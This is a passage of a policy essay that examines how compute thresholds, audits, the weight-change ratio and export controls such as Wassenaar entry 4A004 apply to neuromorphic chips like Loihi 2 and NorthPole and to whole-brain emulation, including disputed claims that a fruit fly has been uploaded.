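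These neuron counts aren't comparable. In July 2025, SpiNNcloud's manufacturer agreed to supply Leipzig University with a much smaller machine, which has about 650,000 cores of the same design. Yet Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud Expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC System* (2025) reports that it can simulate at least 10.5 billion neurons. That is about 16,000 neurons per core, against about 1,000 in Dresden. The cores are small general-purpose processors running software, so the number of neurons depends on how simple the programmer makes each one, and a legal threshold set in neurons would be easy to game.

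At the other extreme, the BrainScaleS-2 system will have about 12,000 neurons once complete, according to EBRAINS's *Scaling up BrainScaleS-2*. Its circuits physically imitate neurons instead of calculating their behavior.

The demonstrations are more modest than the machines' capacities. Darwin Monkey's makers say it has handled logical reasoning, writing and mathematical problems using a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. This is evidence that the machine can run a language model, but little evidence that it can train one. The team also uses the machine to simulate the brains of zebrafish and mice. Leipzig bought its machine for drug discovery, and Sandia researchers have used Loihi 2 to simulate the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. SpiNNcloud (2025) announced that Sandia also has one of its machines for work that includes nuclear deterrence research.

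Before Hala Point, neuromorphic hardware was typically "too trivial and lacking in scale" for notable results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*. The scale has since improved, but none of these demonstrations involves a system that rivals the leading AI models in ability.

### Three tools that might fail

Kashif and colleagues argue that neuromorphic hardware makes three tools regulators rely on ineffective: compute thresholds, inspection of fixed weights, and records of training data. They say the records fail because a chip that learns continuously takes its data from whatever happens around it.

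All three tools could fail on the same device. A camera with a Loihi 2 chip that learns its owner's gestures would use few operations, change its own weights and learn from footage that nobody catalogued. But Kashif and colleagues describe this combination as if it were typical of neuromorphic hardware, and their main numerical example is NorthPole, which has none of the three properties. They also cite IBM's measurements of NorthPole to support the claim that such systems learn continuously, although the weights in the chip's memory didn't change during those measurements.

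Their survey of the law is also partly out of date. They list as current binding law both President Biden's executive order on AI, which has been revoked, and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. The US government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule, which the paper cites for its export controls. The argument about thresholds still holds because the European figure of 10²⁵ FLOP remains in force, but the misalignment is less widespread than the paper suggests.

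### Is NorthPole 73 times more efficient?

In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues at IBM (2024) ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on NorthPole and on several Nvidia GPUs, including the H100, a powerful data-centre chip. They measured output in tokens per second for each card, the circuit board that holds one chip.

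NorthPole: 1,772 tokens/s ÷ 42 W ≈ 42.2 tokens/s per watt

H100: 406 tokens/s ÷ 700 W ≈ 0.58 tokens/s per watt

The ratio is about 73. The two machines were working under different conditions, however. NorthPole used 16 cards together and served a batch of 28 requests at once, whereas the H100 was a single card serving one. Batching matters because a GPU can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for every request in the batch. NorthPole also did its calculations on 4-bit numbers, while the H100 combined 4-bit weights with 16-bit values for the signals passing through the network. (Kashif and colleagues say that the GPUs used 16-bit weights, which is a mistake.)

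When the H100 served 16 requests at once, it produced 3,347 tokens per second, or 4.78 per watt, and NorthPole's efficiency advantage fell to about ninefold. The most efficient GPU in the comparison was the L4, a smaller Nvidia card, which produced 19.18 tokens per second per watt when serving 64 requests at once. NorthPole was 2.2 times as efficient as the L4.

IBM's figure of 73 comes from a comparison with the GPU setting that had the shortest wait, because larger batches make each user wait longer. NorthPole needed about 1 millisecond per token even with 28 requests. The H100 needed 2.5 milliseconds with one request and 4.8 with 16, and the L4 needed 46 with a batch of 64. The figure is therefore fair for customers who need the fastest possible replies, but it is a poor guide for those who only want cheap tokens.

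The power figures are also rough. IBM had no way to measure each GPU's consumption at different batch sizes, so it used one number throughout, and Appuswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the GPUs' efficiency. The 42 W covers only the NorthPole card and leaves out the server around it. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports later measurements of whole servers running a model with 8 billion parameters. Six servers with 84 NorthPole cards drew 10 kilowatts and produced about 9,550 tokens per second, including the time spent reading the prompts, or slightly less than one token per second per watt. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the model was bigger and used more precise numbers, and a GPU's figure would also fall if it included the server. But a regulator would need to specify what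 to include before asking for an efficiency figure.

### Does efficiency get a model under the threshold?

Kashif and colleagues correctly conclude that rules based on FLOP do not capture efficiency gains like NorthPole's. But the thresholds in Europe and California count the computation used to train a model, and NorthPole only ran a model that was already trained.

IBM trained the 3-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, with 16-bit floating-point numbers, on a trillion tokens of computer code. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took about

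6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²² FLOP.

That is less than 1/500 of the European threshold for systemic risk, but only because the model is small. It would be just as far below the threshold on an H100. DeBole and colleagues calculate that an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters would fit on 440 NorthPole cards, but moving it there wouldn't reduce the number of operations used to train it.

Preparing a model for NorthPole can even add to its total training compute. The 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy when IBM reduced the precision of its numbers, so the team trained it further on eight H100s for up to two weeks. The reported batch size, text length and number of steps work out to about 17 billion tokens, or roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

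Kashif and colleagues also estimate that NorthPole needs about a hundred times fewer operations than the H100, based on its "synaptic events", but this doesn't fit the chip's design. NorthPole multiplies matrices as a GPU does, so producing a token with a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 6 billion operations on either chip. NorthPole saves energy mainly by moving less data.

A better argument for worrying about efficient inference is that if a model becomes cheap to run, its owner can let it work longer on each problem or run many more copies, and a training-compute threshold measures neither. A model just below the threshold could do more harm than its training compute would indicate. A better GPU would have the same effect, so this is a reason to look at how people use models, whatever chip they run on.

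A compute threshold would work poorly if somebody trained a capable model on neuromorphic hardware from the start. Training with spikes might take fewer operations, and under the European wording, integer operations might not count at all. Nobody appears to have done this at scale. The on-chip learning in the gesture study was for a small task, and developers of spiking language models have trained them on ordinary chips.

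Training at the scale of the threshold would take a long time on today's machines. Intel rates Hala Point at 20 quadrillion operations per second. At that speed, with no interruptions,

10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁶) = 5 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about 16 years. SpiNNcloud's hardware is more of a contender. heise's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud* reports a rating of up to 0.3 quintillion operations per second, which would reach 10²⁵ in about 13 months. Real training runs get well below a machine's peak rating, and a peak rating doesn't tell us whether anyone has a training method that works on the machine, but the raw speed is no longer absurdly low.

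All About Industries' *Intel builds the largest neuromorphic network to date* gives Hala Point's speed as 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, about a fiftieth of the 20 quadrillion. The larger figure probably includes operations that the machine skips because a neuron is silent or a connection is missing. Whether skipped operations count would make an enormous difference to any threshold for these machines. Settling that seems to me more useful for legislators than settling whether FLOP are obsolete.

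### Auditing a chip that keeps learning

Kashif and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit and argue that neuromorphic systems are hard to examine with any of them. In a black-box audit, the auditor supplies inputs and looks at the outputs. A white-box audit also examines the weights and activity inside the network. An "outside-the-box" audit examines records of the training data and development process.

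The difficulty of white-box audits seems overstated for Loihi 2. Intel's chip is entirely digital, and *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (2023) notes that it contains six conventional processors with direct access to the cores' registers. Somebody with the right software and permission should therefore be able to copy the weights. At one byte for each of 120 million synapses, a full copy takes 120 megabytes. Copying the weights every minute would produce about 170 gigabytes a day, which a data centre could easily store. A battery-powered sensor couldn't store that much, but a daily copy might be practical.

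Chips such as BrainScaleS-2 are harder to audit because their physical components vary slightly, so the same settings can produce different behaviour on two chips. They are also currently the smallest systems.

To replay an incident, an auditor needs the inputs, their timing and a record of the random rounding, as well as a copy of the weights. Kashif and colleagues are right that microscopic differences between weights can change how a whole network behaves, so a nearly accurate replay may still not reproduce the fault.

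A black-box audit can also change the device it tests. If an auditor shows the gesture camera a thousand test gestures while learning is on, the camera learns from them. With learning off, the auditor finds out only how the camera behaves today, and it may behave differently next month.

One solution is for the auditor to freeze the weights and test the camera, then let it learn from a week's worth of deliberately awkward gestures, freeze it again and repeat the test. If accuracy falls from 98% to 91%, the manufacturer has a problem that the first test would have missed. The auditor can also read the learning rule, which stays fixed while the weights change, to see which connections may change and whether anything limits the changes. These checks don't guarantee good behaviour in untested conditions, but the same is true for conventional software that learns from its users' behaviour, so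 the difficulty comes more from learning in use than from the type of chip.

The complaint about data records is the most convincing of the three. Once the camera has processed its footage, it can discard the footage and keep only the altered weights. That protects privacy in one respect, but a visitor who walked through the background cannot find out whether the device learned from them. Keeping the footage would give auditors a record, but it would also leave the manufacturer with recordings from inside people's homes and use some of the power that the chip was supposed to save.

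### What NeuroBench measures

Kashif and colleagues want regulators to build on NeuroBench, the shared set of tests for neuromorphic computing. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) divides the tests into two tracks. The algorithm track tests methods independently of hardware, so researchers can simulate them on an ordinary computer. Its four tasks are learning new categories from a few examples at a time, computer vision, inferring movements from brain signals, and forecasting a chaotic system. The system track measures the speed and efficiency of complete machines.

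Besides accuracy, the algorithm track reports how much memory a model needs, what share of its connections are zero, what share of its neurons are inactive, and how many synaptic operations it performs each time it runs. Suppose 200 inputs feed 100 neurons, which makes 20,000 connections. If a quarter of the weights are zero and one input in ten fires, a chip that skips unnecessary work performs

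20,000 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 1,500 additions.

NeuroBench reports both the 20,000 and the 1,500. Hala Point's ratings blur this distinction, which a legislator could use to set a threshold for spiking networks. NeuroBench's count covers running a model, so it would need to be extended to cover the total for training, which a threshold requires.

NeuroBench is less useful as an audit. Its task of learning from a few examples comes closest to testing a chip that adapts in use, but a good score shows only that the method learned the intended categories, not how the device would respond to misleading or malicious examples.

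### Energy per inference

The first replacement metric Kashif and colleagues propose is the energy a chip uses to produce one output on a standard benchmark. They report that Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while GPUs of similar accuracy use 10 to 30 millijoules, or 4,000 to 12,000 times as much.

As a legal measure, energy per inference has the same weakness as the NorthPole comparison, because it depends on the test conditions. Based on IBM's figures, the same H100 running the same model used 1.7 joules per token when serving one request at a time and 0.21 when serving 16, an eightfold improvement.

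A device can also use little energy per output but a lot in total if it runs often. For example, a device that uses 0.01 millijoules per inference and runs a thousand times a second uses 600 times as much energy overall as one that uses 1 millijoule per inference and runs once a minute.

The more serious objection is that energy use has no clear connection with harm. A face-recognition camera that needs very little power is easier to install on every lamp post, so risk could rise as energy per inference falls.

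### The weight-change ratio

The other proposal addresses learning more directly. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag when a learning rule alters a synapse, and the chip's operator could collect these flags to calculate

weight-change ratio = weights modified in a time window ÷ all weights.

If a chip modifies 2,000 of its million weights in an hour, the ratio is 0.2%. If it modifies 150,000 in the next hour, the ratio jumps to 15%. Kashif and colleagues suggest that such a jump could indicate adaptation, a change in the chip's surroundings or tampering, and that an operator could restrict the device when the ratio passes a set limit. The operator wouldn't have to disclose any weights, which manufacturers may regard as trade secrets.

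This is a sensible alarm that needs few resources, but it can overstate or understate how much a device has changed. The 150,000 changes might each be a single rounding step with no effect on behaviour. Ten large changes to the connections that control whether a vehicle brakes would give a ratio of 0.001%, too low to trigger the alarm.

The ratio also understates slow change. A chip that modifies a different 0.2% of its weights every hour appears almost fixed in each window, but after 500 hours it has modified all of them. Someone could also keep the ratio low by adding a large block of weights that never change, which increases the denominator.

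Comparing the current weights with the approved ones would catch the slow drift, and measuring the size of the changes as well as their number would help with the rounding steps. Neither would identify the ten connections that control the brakes. The operator would have to repeat the safety tests to do that, and a high ratio could be a good reason to repeat them early.

A ratio of zero doesn't by itself show that a system is safe either. Spiking neurons carry their potential from one moment to the next, so a network's recent inputs can affect its behaviour without altering a weight. A model that was dangerous when it shipped can also remain just as dangerous with every weight fixed.

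## Export controls on "neural computers"

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 don't mention brain-inspired machines, but export-control lists have included them since at least 1998. A company needs a government licence to export goods on these lists, which cover weapons and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Entry 4A004 of the dual-use lists covers "neural computers".

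### An entry from the 1990s

The entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses dual-use exports, explains in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) that the group established its lists in 1996 and revises them every year by consensus. The changes bind exporters once member states write them into their own law.

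The list that the Wassenaar Arrangement issued in December 1998 already included neural computers. They shared an entry with optical computers, which calculate with light, and "systolic array" computers, whose users can control the flow of data down to individual logic gates. The same three types of computer make up entry 4A004 today in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), the *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), the EU's list, and Hong Kong's list (Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, *Category 4—Computers*).

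Other entries on the lists have changed a great deal. In 1998 the lists also covered some "expert systems", programs that reason from rules written by specialists, but the computer category no longer includes them. In Hong Kong's list, which records amendments line by line, the performance limit for ordinary computers has six amendment notes from 2006 to 2023, while the line for neural computers has none.

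Wassenaar members have removed entries they considered obsolete. In 2018, BIS carried out changes that ended a control on robots with three-dimensional vision, because the link to military capabilities was too weak, and two outdated controls on machine-tool technology. The entry for neural computers remains, but this is only weak evidence that governments worry about them, because removing an entry takes a proposal and a consensus, and few companies have had a reason to ask for its removal.

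### Which machines fit the definition

The US and UK lists define neural computers in the same words, apart from spelling. They must be "designed or modified to mimic the behavior of a neuron", or of several neurons together. An "i.e." then introduces their distinguishing feature, a "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" among many components, based on previous data. The "i.e." suggests that the second part explains the first, so a chip wouldn't qualify just because its maker calls it brain-inspired.

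Intel's Loihi 2 fits the definition closely, since it imitates neurons and can learn on the chip. The learning is optional, but that shouldn't matter because the definition is based on capability.

The words "and numbers" are harder to satisfy because, read strictly, they require a chip to change how many connections it has as well as how strong they are. An exporter could argue that Loihi 2's learning rules change only the weights. The counterargument is that a connection with a weight of zero carries no signal, so a rule that moves weights to and from zero also changes the number of working connections. The counterargument seems stronger, since the strict reading would exclude most of the chips the entry appears to describe.

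IBM's NorthPole almost certainly falls outside the definition, because it doesn't alter its own weights. Its operator can load new weights trained elsewhere on previous data, but if that were enough, nearly every programmable processor would be a neural computer.

A GPU also falls outside the entry, even while it trains a neural network. Training changes the network's weights, but these are numbers in memory that software rewrites. Nothing in the GPU's hardware is specific to changing connections, and the same GPU could render a film. The entry therefore doesn't cover the machines on which developers have built nearly all of today's powerful AI.

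SpiNNcloud's computers are a borderline case. They are designed to simulate large networks of neurons, which fits the first half of the definition, but their cores are small general-purpose processors, and much of the learning takes place in software. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid 4A004 could similarly move its learning rule into software. Renaming the product would help much less, because the definition depends on what the hardware can do.

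The definition fits living neurons poorly. A culture changes its connections in response to previous data, but it is made of neurons rather than mimicking them. A brain emulation running on ordinary processors isn't covered, because the entry is about hardware.

Chips may also come under a related entry. The UK list includes "neural network integrated circuits" at 3A001.a.9, with no definition or performance limit. Taken literally, this could cover NorthPole and many of the AI accelerators that 4A004 does not. Under a general note, however, chips permanently programmed or designed for a specific function in other equipment take the control status of that equipment. The US list marks the same number "Reserved", so the same inference chip could need a licence as a neural network circuit when it leaves Britain but not when it leaves the United States.

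### What a licence covers

In the US, 4A004 requires a licence on national security grounds for destinations marked on an official country chart. An exception allows some shipments worth up to $5,000. The category sets no minimum number of neurons or speed, so it includes both a circuit board with a hundred artificial neurons that learn and Hala Point, which has more than a billion neurons.

The controls cover neural computers, their specially designed components, software for developing or producing them, and the necessary "technology", which includes blueprints, formulae and source code. An engineer who emails an unpublished chip design to a colleague abroad may therefore need a licence. The controls on technology exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, so most academic papers on learning rules are unaffected.

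### Adjusted Peak Performance

The lists control ordinary digital computers by speed. Under entry 4A003, a computer is controlled if its Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) exceeds 70 weighted teraFLOPS, where one teraFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations per second. For each processor, the exporter counts the additions and multiplications it can perform per clock cycle on floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long, multiplies by the clock frequency to get a rate R, and applies a weight W:

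APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

W is 0.9 for vector processors, which work on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. Suppose a computer has four vector processors that share memory, and each performs 10,000 of these operations per cycle at 2 gigahertz. Each has a rate of 20 teraFLOPS, so

APP = 4 × 0.9 × 20 = 72,

which is just over the limit. With four non-vector processors of the same speed, the score would be 24.

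A processor that can't handle 64-bit floating-point numbers has a rate of zero by definition. Loihi 2's neuron cores use integer and fixed-point arithmetic, so their rate is zero. Hala Point combines 1,152 of these chips, but its neuron cores still have a rate of zero. The conventional processors on each chip would add to the total only if they could do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. NorthPole's rate is also zero, because its longest numbers have 16 bits.

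This wasn't always so. The measure that the Wassenaar Arrangement used in 1998, called composite theoretical performance, gave partial credit for shorter numbers and for integer arithmetic. It multiplied a processor's calculating rate by

L = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96).

For 64-bit numbers L is 1, and for 8-bit numbers it is about 0.42. A processor with an effective rate of 6,000 million 8-bit operations per second would have scored 2,500, above the limit of 2,000 at the time. APP suits scientific simulations that need 64-bit precision. But neural networks work well with much shorter numbers, so APP is a poor measure of a machine's AI capability.

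### Total processing performance

For advanced AI chips, the US uses a different number. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the aim of these controls as restricting China's ability to obtain technologies that would modernise its military. The measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula includes a factor of 2 to count it as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. A chip that performs 300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, which is the main US threshold. The UK has adopted the same formula with a threshold of 6,000.

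TPP counts integer operations, unlike APP and the EU's thresholds for AI models. The US rules also use "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A 300-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 6.7. That exceeds the limit of 5.92 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, so the strictest controls can apply. An 800-square-millimetre chip with the same TPP has a density of 2.5, which is too low for any of the thresholds.

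A chip with all-or-nothing spikes adds weights without multiplying anything, so a literal reading of the rule gives it a TPP of zero. A regulator could reasonably argue that adding a weight is the same as multiplying it by 1 and then adding it. Loihi 2 avoids this problem because its spikes can carry integers, which the chip multiplies by the weights.

Hala Point's rating gives a rough score for Loihi 2. Intel's 20 quadrillion operations per second, divided among 1,152 chips, comes to about 17.4 trillion each. If these are 8-bit operations and the rating already counts a multiply-accumulate as two, then

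TPP ≈ 17.4 × 8 ≈ 139,

or about 3% of the US threshold. Even this is probably too generous. If a chip can handle both sparse and dense calculations, the rules use the dense figure, which gives no credit for skipped work. Hala Point's lower rating of 380 trillion synaptic operations per second is about 0.33 trillion per chip. Counting each one as a multiply-accumulate gives a TPP of about 5.

These scores are low partly because TPP applies to one chip at a time. On the higher rating, Hala Point's chips have a combined TPP of about 160,000, or 33 times the US threshold, but no single chip comes near it. The UK's related control on whole computers applies only if they contain at least one chip above the threshold. A large cluster of weak GPUs would also escape these controls.

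The US list also combines the two approaches. A neural computer that reaches the AI-chip thresholds moves into a stricter part of the entry, 4A004.z, and one that reaches the highest thresholds can need a licence for any destination. The rule for AI chips gives "neural processors" and "in-memory processors" as examples, but it covers them only if they reach the thresholds.

### Does anyone use the entry?

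There is little public evidence that officials apply the definition of neural computers, and no published licensing decision appears to depend on it. Exporters may still use it without leaving a public record, because licence applications are generally confidential and companies usually classify their own products.

Recent attention to 4A004 has focused on high performance. In April 2024, BIS exempted certain "less sensitive" chips and computers from a policy of normally refusing licences. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024) lists 4A004.z among the affected entries. That part of 4A004 covers machines that reach the AI-chip thresholds, so the change does not show how officials treat a slow chip that learns.

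A number is also easier to check than a resemblance to a brain. In January 2026, BIS (2026) began reviewing exports of some advanced chips to China and Macau case by case. One condition is that an independent laboratory in the United States verify the product's performance through testing. A laboratory could also test whether a chip changes its own weights, but not whether its designers meant to mimic a neuron. To determine that, an official would need design documents or the maker's publicity.

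Controlling computers by architecture covers some hardware that the performance measures miss. Loihi 2 scores zero or nearly zero on both measures but probably falls under 4A004. If someone trained a dangerous model on a large machine of this kind, governments could already use that entry to control exports of the hardware.

Entry 4A004 treats all neural computers alike, so a camera with a small chip that learns its owner's gestures could raise the same legal question as a military research machine. A note to entry 4A003 gives an ordinary computer the status of the equipment that contains it, provided the computer is an essential but minor part. Entry 4A004 has no such note, so the camera's maker would have to argue that it is selling a camera and not a computer. A minimum performance level would exempt most small devices, but it would require a measure that is meaningful for spiking chips.

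Export controls also don't cover domestic use. A British company can build a neural computer, train it on any data it chooses and use it in Britain without a licence under 4A004. If the company applies to sell the machine abroad, officials will mainly consider who is buying it and what the buyer might do with it. They have no general duty to find out whether the machine behaves safely.

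## Whole-brain emulation

Nobody has yet emulated a mouse or human brain, so most of the risks of whole-brain emulation lie in the future. Their timing matters for the law, because emulation might arrive well after highly capable AI and might even depend on it.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

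### Recording, mapping and running

To make an emulation, researchers record the activity of a living brain, map its connections, and then build a model that runs. Recording has to come first because mapping destroys the brain.

No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling the individual neurons apart. The closest are recordings of about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. These recordings typically take between 1 and 30 images a second, too few to catch every spike. In people, surgeons can insert a probe that records around 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a complete human brain at this level of detail will never be feasible. Anyone emulating a person would therefore have to work out how most of the neurons behave from their structure and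 chemistry.

Mapping has advanced further. To map a brain, a laboratory preserves it chemically, cuts it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographs them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far.

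The largest human sample mapped in comparable detail is a cubic millimetre of cortex from a patient who had epilepsy surgery. It contains about 16,000 cells, and reviewers had fully checked only 104 of them. Electron microscopes also reveal little about the chemistry that affects how strongly one neuron influences another, such as which receptors are at a synapse.

To run the model, programmers replace each neuron with equations. The simplest equations describe the leaky units used in spiking networks. More detailed versions divide each neuron into compartments and calculate the flow of charged particles through its membrane. Models of the worm now reproduce some of its basic movements. In 2024, a team ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 GPUs, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The simulation was a good test of the hardware but did not copy any person's brain, because the team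 had no human connectome and estimated the connections from medical scans with a resolution of 3 millimetres.

Most such models also leave out long-term plasticity, so they can't form lasting memories. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report, identifies a lack of experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

Some projects try to model the human brain without copying a particular one. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train such a model on data that scientists will collect over five years. The model could predict brain activity well without reproducing the neural connections of any particular person.

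### The virtual fruit fly

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco startup Eon Systems, claimed a much bigger advance. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) called a virtual fly "a real uploaded animal". In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the method. When the virtual fly's leg touches sugar, software activates the matching taste neurons in a brain model. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time. The software then reads a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body in real flies, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "go forward". The body follows the instructions for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes, and the cycle repeats.

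The brain model came from a 2024 study led by Philip Shiu, who also worked on the demonstration. It has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The number of synapses between two neurons determines the strength of their connection, and the predicted chemical messenger determines whether it excites or inhibits. Shiu's team fitted only one number, which scales the strength of every synapse. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

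| Part | Where it came from | Main simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Map of an adult female fly's brain | Synapse counts stand in for measured strengths |
| Neurons | Standard leaky equations | Silent without input, no learning or hormones |
| Vision | A separate model of the fly's visual system | Barely affects what the fly does |
| Link from brain to body | A few command neurons | Eon chose some of the mappings by hand |
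| Movement | An existing virtual body, NeuroMechFly | Controllers had already learned to imitate real flies |

The last two rows show the main weakness. The brain model doesn't coordinate the six legs, because the body's controllers already generate the walking. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could replace the brain model (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward), and the video would look much the same.

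Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) adds that the video combines two brain models. The flickering neurons on the right of the screen come from the visual model, and the other model selects the movements of the fly on the left. A viewer would naturally assume the visible activity was driving the fly. Eon Systems calls the visual activity "somewhat decorative", and its technical account is much more cautious than Andregg's announcement.

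Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy". The figure probably comes from Shiu's original model, which had no body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, including which neurons respond to particular tastes. (Shiu co-wrote the report and owns shares in Eon.) That result is impressive for a model with one fitted number, and good evidence that wiring contains a lot of information about function. But the figure doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

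In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), several researchers objected to the word "upload". Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, said the claim that a fly had been uploaded wasn't credible. Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, said Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal called it an open question whether anyone could upload an animal. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, would drop the phrase "uploaded animal" because emulating a brain leaves out the rest of the animal.

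Andregg stood by the claim and told The Verge that uploading comes in degrees. That is reasonable, but it would mean that Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, as is any other model that uses a connectome. The word "uploading" also suggests that a particular animal has been moved into the computer. Eon combined data from several flies, and its model contains nothing that any of them had learned.

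The new map of the male fly led to more demonstrations in September, including a fly brain that appeared to play Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code was available didn't complete the loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained heavily on one track and couldn't play others.

A regulator couldn't rely on a video to tell whether a system was an emulation. The Carboncopies Foundation proposes comparing the system's internal activity with a living animal's, for example by checking whether both have the same internal compass. It also proposes testing whether the system contains a specific individual's memories. These tests would help a regulator decide whether an emulation deserves protection, but a system could fail them and still be dangerous.

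### What a human brain would cost

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and 170 trillion is a reasonable working figure.

Mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at the $100 per neuron of recent zebrafish projects. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, and budgets $100 billion for a human connectome. With current electron microscopes, imaging alone would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

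A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. If engineers can combine the best sample preparation with the fastest existing optics, a scan might take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion. Nobody has tried it on anything close to the size of a human brain.

People would also have to check the map. Reviewers of the human sample spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, which for a whole brain comes to

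3.5 × (86 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹¹ hours,

or about 150 million years of full-time work. A recent AI system reportedly made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. That would still leave nearly two million years of work, but this is the part of the process that AI seems most likely to take over.

The raw images would occupy 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Researchers have already demonstrated compression by a factor of 128, which would reduce this to around 20 exabytes, an amount the largest companies could store.

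Running the model is a separate cost. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a moderately detailed version in which each neuron has five compartments and each synapse has short-term changes in strength. It needs about 3.45 million FLOP/s per neuron and 80,000 per synapse, so the total for real-time operation is

(86 × 10⁹ × 3.45 × 10⁶) + (170 × 10¹² × 8 × 10⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Synapses account for 98% of the computing power needed for whole-brain emulation. The total is uncertain because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the range at 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s.

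Most of the synapse calculations are also wasted. The model updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although a typical neuron fires only a few times a second. If the computer updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, each update takes about 100 operations. At one spike per synapse per second, the synapses need about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in total, and the neurons, which need 3 × 10¹⁷, account for most of the computation. Long-term learning and routing spikes between processors add to this, so a plausible total is 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

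### Is running a brain "training"?

At 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, an emulation would perform as many operations as the EU's threshold for systemic risk in

10²⁵ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 714,000 seconds,

or just over eight days. At the lower rates, it would take about four months (at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) to thirteen months (at 3 × 10¹⁷). These lower rates assume that the computer uses 16-bit numbers where it can and count such an operation as half of a 32-bit one. The European Commission ignores precision when it counts, so the legal total could build up about twice as fast.

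But the threshold counts only training, so running an emulation with fixed connections would add nothing to its total.

The answer is less clear for an emulation that learns. A living brain has no separate training phase, because its synapses change as it thinks, and a faithful emulation would work the same way. A lawyer could argue that all of the emulation's computation counts towards the threshold, because it contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, which is the Commission's test. On that reading, the emulation would cross the threshold after eight days of ordinary activity.

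A narrower reading would count only the operations that change the synapses. At one spike a second and about 100 operations for each change, these come to about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and the emulation would take almost 19 years to reach the threshold. The choice of what to count therefore changes the result by a factor of 800, even though the emulation's capabilities stay the same.

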